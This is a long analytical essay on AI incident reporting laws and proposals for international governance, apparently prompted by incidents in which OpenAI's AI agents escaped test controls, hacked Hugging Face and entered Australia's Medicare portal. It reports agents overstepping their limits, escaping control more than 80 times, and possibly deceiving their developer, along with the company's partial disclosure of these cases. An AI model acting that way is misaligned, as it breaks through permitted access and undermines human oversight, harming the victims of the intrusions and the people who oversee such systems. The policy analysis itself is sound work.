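Neither OpenAI nor the authorities appear to have said publicly whether the company reported the Hugging Face incident to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI in early September, but that report followed the use of a website and so seems to concern the German wiki. Regulators can hold a report without announcing it, so OpenAI may have filed one about Hugging Face, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting laws worked in the best-known AI incident of the year.

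It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out most of California's definition. The clause on deception might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, since the evaluation tested hacking ability and may not have been designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the deception pointed to a large enough increase in risk. If the clause did apply, the 15-day reporting deadline passed no later than 5 August, counting from the public announcement.

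Access to five datasets would meet the EU definition if it seriously harmed property or breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. A lawyer could probably make a reasonable case either way.

### The lawsuit California chose to bring

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. On its first page, the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a statute on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

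The state is not suing under SB 53 or for failure to report. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but press accounts of the claims do not mention a violation of SB 53.

The choice is notable because the Attorney General is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. Bonta has not explained the choice, but the older laws have advantages for a prosecutor. Under them, the state does not have to prove that an event fits SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and that its testing endangered people, whether or not anyone was hurt.

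California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. The state's other demands, which include court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, could matter more to the company.

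The investigation also produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about only 27 of these cases, roughly a third. The figures come from one side of an undecided lawsuit, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Still, they provide the best available estimate of how much a leading developer leaves out when it decides for itself what to publish.

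OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri cites the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new reporting framework, and promises to keep working with the Attorney General. His complaint about being singled out has some merit, since a prosecutor with limited staff has to choose targets and OpenAI had the most visible incident, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

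California sued OpenAI even though the company brings the state a lot of money. Venture capital for AI helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus in 2026, and half of that investment involved just OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is a single case, and the victim was an American company, so it is weak evidence of whether a host state would act as firmly for a foreign government such as Australia's.

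### Why computer-crime law fits badly

A person who broke into the Medicare portal could face prosecution under laws that many countries have harmonised. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, and both Australia and the United States are parties. It requires them to criminalise accessing a computer system without right, but only when this is done "intentionally". Its other computer offences also require intent, and the official commentary leaves the meaning of that word to national law.

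In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff asked for statistics on medicine spending. The agent went past the restrictions, but criminal law does not treat software as a person who can form an intention. The convention's rules on corporate liability do not solve this, because they still require a human to have committed the crime. That human must be either a senior person acting for the company's benefit or someone under the company's authority who was able to commit the offence because a senior person supervised them poorly.

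A prosecutor could try to show that staff knew an agent would almost certainly break in, which some legal systems treat as intention. A country could also go further than the convention and punish recklessness. But California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, and foreseeability is usually a test for negligence. So the same facts can support a civil suit without amounting to a crime under the convention.

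Nobody in Australia tested whether OpenAI had broken the law, though Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised that question, and several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. Government sources thought a breach unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have reported it.

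### What Australia's review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review with the country's cybersecurity and AI bodies. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the full report secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Any findings on OpenAI's legal liability are therefore unknown.

Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This scope would fit the Medicare case much better than the EU or Californian definitions because it does not depend on serious harm. Another recommendation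 extends to near misses and suggests legal protection for developers that come forward. The government has not said how many days companies would have to report.

The review also proposed looking at a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove inadequate precautions instead of an intention to break in. Courts would need to decide which precautions are reasonable, and could use an agreed national or international safety standard to do so.

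Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants criminal liability for the people who run AI companies, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". OpenAI is not expected to face penalties over Medicare.

The Australian government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it quickly. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, says laws work only when capable professionals put them into practice. He asks where those people are in the plan.

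## The case for a binding international minimum

If Australia passes its planned law, OpenAI will have to tell the Australian government promptly about the next intrusion. The law will not help Kenya or Barbados if an AI agent breaks into a system there, and a small country that copied it might struggle to make a company in San Francisco obey. Supporters of a binding international minimum want the states that host frontier developers to impose the same basic duties on them, so that a country's protection no longer depends on its own legislature and the size of its market. Albanese endorsed a call of this kind on 21 September, about two days after his office learned of the Medicare intrusion.

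### What the calls ask for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. It calls for companies to have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

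The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on themselves. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement binds nobody and leaves the thresholds undefined, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but asked for practical solutions.

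At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

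This would set a minimum, but perhaps not a legally binding one. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit aimed only for principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to write the framework.

In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Developers would at first have to keep these systems physically disconnected from outside networks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to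 oversee advanced AI*, the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient. A month earlier, six large AI and chip companies had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agree and blame some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. This arguably helps the case for a minimum, because if better isolation of test environments would have stopped the agents, governments could require it now without first settling how dangerous future AI will be.

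The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025, calls for a treaty. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no AI developer or user may do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign does not endorse a particular list of prohibitions, but its examples include systems that replicate themselves without human permission and systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them.

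Enforcement would have three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and impose "severe penalties", and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. For 2026, the campaign sought only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. In late November, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions.

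The most detailed division of labour between national authorities and an international body comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. The group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposed its own red lines as a way to coordinate states. A statement from Venice later that year, reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, explains how governments might apply them. Developers would have to prove to their national authorities that a system will not cross a red line. An international body would bring those authorities together and ensure every state adopts minimum measures, such as registering models and setting "tripwires", warning levels that trigger further action. It could later verify what each state does.

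The Venice plan leaves enforcement to national authorities but adds a check on them. The leaders' call might eventually do the same, since the institution it proposes that states explore would "enable verification". The calls differ on who must report. The leaders want governments to share incident reports with each other, while the scientists want a common registry, which could work only if companies had to supply the entries.

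### Why each state would choose to be lax

The main argument for a binding minimum is that each state has a reason to undercut the others. Suppose two states each host a frontier developer and must decide whether to enforce safety rules strictly. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the state.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
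| **State A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If two neighbouring states both have strict AI safety rules, both are safer and neither loses business to the other. If both are lax, neither gains an advantage and both have more accidents. If only one is lax, it attracts investment and still benefits from its neighbour's caution, while the strict state loses investment and remains exposed to accidents that start in the lax one.

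If State B is strict, State A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A gets one point more by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax enforcement and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The red lines campaign describes it as a "race to the bottom", in which companies escape regulation by moving to less strict jurisdictions. Guterres used the same phrase in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

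A treaty does not solve this by itself. Both states could sign one, write strict rules into national law and leave their inspectors without staff. "Strict" and "lax" in the table refer to enforcement, so a state that has a demanding law but does not enforce it still counts as lax. It gets 4 against a strict neighbour and 2 against a lax one. These are the same payoffs as before, so each state still does better by being lax.

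The treaty has to penalise lax enforcement. The penalty, *c*, could be a fine, lost trade or damage to the state's reputation. Against a strict neighbour, a lax state then gets 4 − *c*, while a strict one gets 3. Against a lax neighbour, a lax state gets 2 − *c*, while a strict one gets 1. Strictness is the better choice in both cases if *c* > 1. At a penalty of 1.5, a lax state gets 2.5 against a strict neighbour and 0.5 against a lax one, so both states choose to be strict. At a penalty of 0.5, they both stay lax.

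A state incurs this penalty only if others notice its lax enforcement. If they notice it one time in four, the penalty must exceed 4, the highest payoff in the table, for the expected penalty to exceed 1. Rare fines are ineffective against companies for the same reason.

The effect of a penalty also depends on who imposes it. If only strict states punish lax ones, a state with a lax neighbour faces no penalty for being lax, so it still prefers the payoff of 2 from being lax to the 1 it would get from being strict. If the penalty is high enough, there are two stable outcomes, both states strict or both lax, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A treaty without a court could then help by giving each state reason to expect the other to be strict, provided each can check that the other is.

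Some host governments may be less tempted to enforce laxly than the payoffs in the table imply. California, for example, sued OpenAI despite the money the company brings to the state. A host that values its own safety enough will enforce strictly without a treaty. The argument for a binding minimum is strongest when the host keeps the benefits of lax enforcement while other countries suffer much of the damage.

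### Notice, common definitions and changes of government

AI incidents already cause damage abroad, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI chose to tell it. Guterres said at a summit in India in February that "AI does not stop at borders", according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). When an interviewer in Bridgetown asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, she agreed that it should.

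Poorer countries especially need notice because they are less able to find an intrusion themselves. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six, Mediafax reports. The same shortage limits what a notice can achieve, since somebody has to read the email and fix the security hole. Even Australia was slow to pass on OpenAI's warning. This is one reason the leaders and Guterres combine common standards with help for countries that lack expertise.

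Common definitions would make reports comparable. Without them, if the EU received 40 incident reports in a year and California received ten, nobody could tell whether AI had failed more often in Europe or the EU's definition had covered more events. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres wants "comparable assessments and common terminology", though he does not want a single model for every country. If governments also recognised each other's tests, as the Venice statement proposes, developers could avoid repeating the same evaluation in every market, which would give them their own reason to support a minimum. OpenAI's Sam Altman told G7 leaders in June that the world needs a forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

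Supporters can also argue that law outlasts the government that made it. American policy in 2026 shows how quickly arrangements without a treaty can change. In June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply. In October, the administration lifted a separate block that had stopped American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety tests. Britain's ability to test the models had depended on a decision that the White House could reverse at will. A treaty obligation would be harder to drop, but treaties commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice, so it would mainly delay a government hostile to the rules.

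### Making market access depend on the rules

Some supporters do not want to wait for host states to consent. Under conditional market access, a state admits a product or company only if the company, or its home state, meets a standard. allAfrica reports that French President Emmanuel Macron, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, proposed making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The Paris Call is a voluntary text of November 2026 that includes shared alerts about serious incidents, and by then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it.

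This would put real pressure on companies that want foreign customers, even if their own government refuses to join. But Macron's condition, at least as reported, is that they agree to the principles. A company could sign, keep its customers and change nothing. The penalty needs to fall on companies that ignore the rules, and Macron's would fall only on those that refuse to sign. The Venice statement avoids this problem by making access depend on compliance with global standards, though someone would then have to verify compliance, which is much harder than checking a signature. Mottley suggested a third version in Bridgetown, in which a government buys access to a model only if it can cut that access off in an emergency.

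The threat to close a market also works only if the host state wants that market open. In June, the US government itself cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Macron responded by pleading for continued access, and he also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. A country that fears losing the best models can't easily threaten to refuse them, though a large group of countries acting together would have more leverage than France alone.

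The conditional AI safety treaty would put the pressure on development instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed it in a 2025 review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be audited, along with their developers' information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if it found the risks unacceptable. This addresses paper compliance more directly than Macron's proposal does, because the network could act even if the host state's inspectors did not. It would also require much more of the host state, which would have to let the network halt work at its most valuable companies.

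### If the United States and China stay out

The United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, have shown little sign of joining a treaty. After Bridgetown, Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from either country. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level in the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July, and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

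One of the red lines campaign's answers is that a coalition of smaller states can make binding law without the great powers, as with the treaties banning landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017). Those treaties show that it can be done, but the states that joined the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up. Most of the 22 signatories of the leaders' call likewise host no leading developer, and the outcome of the game above depends on the states that do.

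The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 during the Cold War, as evidence that rivals have cooperated before. That example weakens its case, because the convention had no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example, since its verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. But inspectors can count chemical stockpiles, and the Venice scientists said in 2024 that checking an AI developer's claims without exposing its secrets still needed research, for which they requested international funds.

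Recent diplomacy between the United States and China somewhat strengthens the supporters' case. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. AI was on the agenda again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The two governments had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but that was probably an easy promise, because neither side had much to gain from breaking it. A country would have more to gain from breaking a rule that slows down its best AI company, and talks alone create no penalty for doing so.

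The campaign's broadest reply is that cooperation is "the most rational form of national self-interest" when the threat is global and irreversible. Both states do prefer mutual cooperation (a payoff of 3) to mutual racing (2), but each can still gain by cheating, which creates the dilemma. The reply works only if leaders come to believe that the danger of racing outweighs the advantage of winning, which would change the payoffs. President Trump does not appear to believe this. In September he strongly opposed AI safety measures, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*.

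The 22 signatories could still bind themselves to a common definition of an incident and a duty to warn each other. Canada or Germany would then have to tell Australia about an intrusion it knew of, but the United States, where OpenAI is based, would not.

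## The case for national rules and voluntary alignment

The Trump administration objects to a treaty because it wants Americans to make their own AI rules and does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Other sceptics, who have no stake in American power, think that the countries asking for a treaty cannot bring one about, or that its definitions would be out of date before it took effect. None of these positions rules out sharing information about AI incidents, and governments and companies have already set up some ways to do this without a treaty.

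### Sovereignty and the lead over China

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained why to the Security Council. He said Americans' elected representatives will legislate for Americans, and urged other governments to "do the same for your people". Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) also quotes his warning that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

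This is partly an argument about accountability, because voters who dislike a national AI law can elect people to repeal it, whereas changing a treaty takes the agreement of many other governments. The administration also worries about who would write international rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), it complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

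The administration has not applied the principle consistently. The EU legislated for its own people when it passed the AI Act, yet Nextgov reports that American officials have warned it against regulating AI further. At home, the federal government has relied heavily on requests. An executive order from June asks developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, which Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes as voluntary. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios also pointed to existing law-enforcement tools for dealing with harmful uses of AI. These facts don't refute the argument about accountability, but they leave other countries waiting for American rules that may not come.

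After Xi Jinping's visit in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. A treaty that capped the capabilities of AI models would eliminate that lead, because American companies would have to stop at the cap and Chinese companies would reach it about a year later. Inspections could also reveal American companies' secrets to China.

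A duty to warn other governments about incidents would burden the leader far less, and the administration has been more flexible about it. At the same summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, with talks scheduled for November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Still, if Washington is willing to exchange warnings with its main rival, fear of losing its lead can't be much of a reason to refuse to exchange them with Australia.

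### What states without frontier developers can achieve

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks supporters of AI safety are wasting their effort on treaties. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that countries without a frontier developer can do little to change how American and Chinese companies build AI. He also thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power doesn't want it to have any.

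He accepts that rules in one market once changed companies' behaviour elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did. But he thinks this worked because few politicians were paying attention. Officials settled the details, companies built their compliance systems around them, and the rules were hard to undo by the time opposition formed. AI now gets too much political attention for this to happen again. A developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the White House for help, and European governments have reason to fear retaliation.

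Leicht also believes that the attempt backfires, because American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European regulation. He would rather see these countries invest in defences against AI misuse and protect their economies from disruption. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

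Since Leicht wrote, the EU's AI Office has begun sending developers formal requests for information, and the Commission has received an incident report from OpenAI. So a jurisdiction without a frontier developer can get some information from one based elsewhere. But Leicht's prediction is about enforcement that seriously hurts a company, and requests for documents barely test that prediction.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, are also pessimistic, though for more structural reasons. Their *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that the American government has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. China is "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot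 accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Most international institutions cannot enforce anything against either country, and the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken its texts.

Companies also hold most of the data on what AI models can do and how they fail. Regulators lack the computing power and staff to check for themselves. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private labs spend in a week.

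These obstacles are most serious for an international inspectorate. A common rule with national enforcement would need less trust and less money. The companies' control of the data is a reason to require them to report, since a regulator that cannot inspect the data itself must rely on them for it. For that purpose, it matters less whether the duty comes from a treaty or a national law.

Wilkinson and colleagues do not oppose treaties either. They expect governments to agree on one only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they want "off-the-shelf" texts drafted in advance. Their paper came out in March, before the summer's intrusions, which led to Australia's legislative plans and many calls for common rules. But governments have not begun negotiating a treaty, so it would apparently take a worse crisis to make them start.

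### Definitions that go out of date

Diplomacy is slow compared with how quickly AI changes. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, made this point about a Security Council debate on AI, noting that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. Leicht similarly calls the EU's AI Act a snapshot of what people assumed about AI in 2023.

The Medicare intrusion supports the case for national rules. The EU settled its definition of a serious incident in 2024, and California did so in 2025. By mid-2026, an AI agent had broken into a foreign government's website in a way that probably met neither definition. A treaty that copied either one would have had the same gap, and dozens of governments would have had to agree to close it. National and EU law can change faster. The Omnibus was still a proposal in December 2025 and was in force by the following July, while the Council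 of Europe's AI convention was still awaiting ratifications two years after it opened for signature.

A treaty can keep up with changing technology by putting its technical details in an annex that the parties can amend by a quicker procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. It can also leave out details that will soon be outdated. A threshold of 10^25 computing operations may mean little in five years, but a duty to warn another country when a domestic company's AI agent has broken into that country's computers would make sense for much longer. The timing argument is therefore good against a long, detailed treaty but fairly weak against a short one about giving notice.

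### A common reporting form

Those who prefer voluntary alignment to a treaty can point to work already under way. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees distributed governance emerging from many forums that work on the same problems without requiring uniform rules. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

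The most developed common form for reporting AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025) designed it by collecting 88 items from four existing tools: two AI incident trackers, a system for classifying AI systems and a list of product recalls. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the tools and added 19 that supplied important missing details.

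Only seven of the resulting 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company that developed it are optional. A security researcher reporting the Medicare intrusion could have completed the form without entering OpenAI or Australia in those fields. A government can make more items mandatory, but its reports will then match everyone else's less closely.

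The OECD's definitions are broader than the EU's. An "incident" need not cause serious harm, and a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, can be reported on the same form. The Medicare intrusion would probably have qualified as at least a hazard. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) sets out what a report should contain, but it lists the framework as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues designed it to complement national rules.

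### When an incident should go to other governments

A shared form also does not settle which incidents other countries need to hear about. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding this, which they first published in April. For each incident, governments either coordinate a response ("escalate"), share information or offer support ("alert"), or take no international action ("discard").

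The assessor first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that no existing exclusion applies, such as one for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, before anyone has confirmed any harm:

- a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken a model's weights
- a developer has lost control of a model

The World Health Organization has a similar list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must always report, even if there is only one case.

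For anything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges any matches together with the new one. The assessor then rates the harm on a five-level scale and asks whether containing it requires several countries, and whether the damage is irreversible and affects other countries. An incident that meets none of these criteria can still lead to an alert if it was a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share.

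Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action. Grouping changed the outcome for sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which appeared at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would have scored too low to escalate, but the whole series scored high enough.

The criteria worked poorly for harm that has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because such cases occur everywhere and all the time, they always meet the cross-border test, so an alert would either be permanent or never be issued. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of cases and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

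Under these criteria, the Hugging Face attack would have gone straight to escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The Medicare intrusion arguably would have too, and if not, it should have led to an alert. That is a better result than the EU and Californian definitions offer. But somebody has to notice an incident first, and OpenAI missed both when they happened. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* adds that intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

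### Sharing between companies, and the precedent from finance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing channel between developers. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. They exchange information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

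Under these terms, companies may well tell each other things they would not tell a regulator. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much it achieved. The Forum is exploring how to include governments, but they are not yet part of the arrangement. Australia would therefore not have heard about the Medicare intrusion through this channel, even if OpenAI had shared everything about it there.

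Finance is further along. A bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to regulators in several countries, each with its own form. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, published a common format for these reports, called FIRE. Each authority decides whether and how far to use it. This is close to what the sceptics want for AI, because the reports become comparable without a treaty or an international regulator.

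However, banks fill in the common forms because their own regulators require it. In the EU, the duty comes from a binding regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, whose thresholds Gomez and colleagues recommend as a model for AI. They cover, among others, incidents that affect more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, last over 24 hours, or cost more than €100,000. Financial companies must also combine related incidents that share a root cause. In most countries, the OECD's form has no such legal duty behind it, so finance is a precedent for adding a common format to binding duties, but a poor one for replacing those duties with a format.

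### Whether the EU's rules spread through the market

A treaty would also be less necessary if companies applied the strictest large market's rules everywhere. This is called the Brussels Effect, and Wilkinson and colleagues say it has "yet to materialize" in AI. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views of whether it will.

Christoph (2026) argues that companies can comply with AI rules differently in each market. To obey the GDPR, they had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made no sense to keep weaker systems for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere. Only documents such as risk assessments and disclosures change, so a company can give European customers the full set and everyone else the legal minimum.

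Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI will apply its safety measures worldwide. The measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost too much.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Safety rules may eventually require changes to those models, and the EU could then influence them if it specifies its requirements early enough. Both views rest on the same comparison of costs. Suppose an EU safety measure costs a developer €20 million to apply to its one worldwide model, while a separate European version would cost €100 million. The developer will apply the measure everywhere. If instead the EU demands a disclosure that costs €2 million to prepare for Europe and €10 million for all markets, the developer will make it only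 in Europe. (These figures are invented.)

Incident reporting is divisible, because a developer can report to the EU and not to Australia at no extra cost. Monitoring is less divisible, since a company that watches its agents more closely to satisfy the EU will probably catch more incidents elsewhere too. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and rules for products on the European market may not cover such agents. The market could therefore spread some of the EU's safety measures but do little to get incidents reported across borders.

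### The reply on late reports

Voluntary promises have a poor record so far. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and September's White House accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts legal reporting duties but wants them to be narrow, with near misses and other minor events left to voluntary channels. It argues that if the law requires a report of every anomaly, regulators will receive too many to find the serious ones. Companies will also share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Very short deadlines produce unreliable reports because nobody has had time to find the cause. A duty to report also does not give the recipient the capacity to respond. In Australia, for example, OpenAI's email sat unread for about 36 hours.

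The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its concern about volume is reasonable. Its argument about deadlines is weaker, because the EU's Article 73 already lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later. OpenAI could have told Australia in two sentences that an agent had entered the portal and that it was still investigating. Leaving minor events to voluntary channels is also risky when the company decides what is minor. Ministers called the impact of the Medicare intrusion minor but still wanted to know about it in June.

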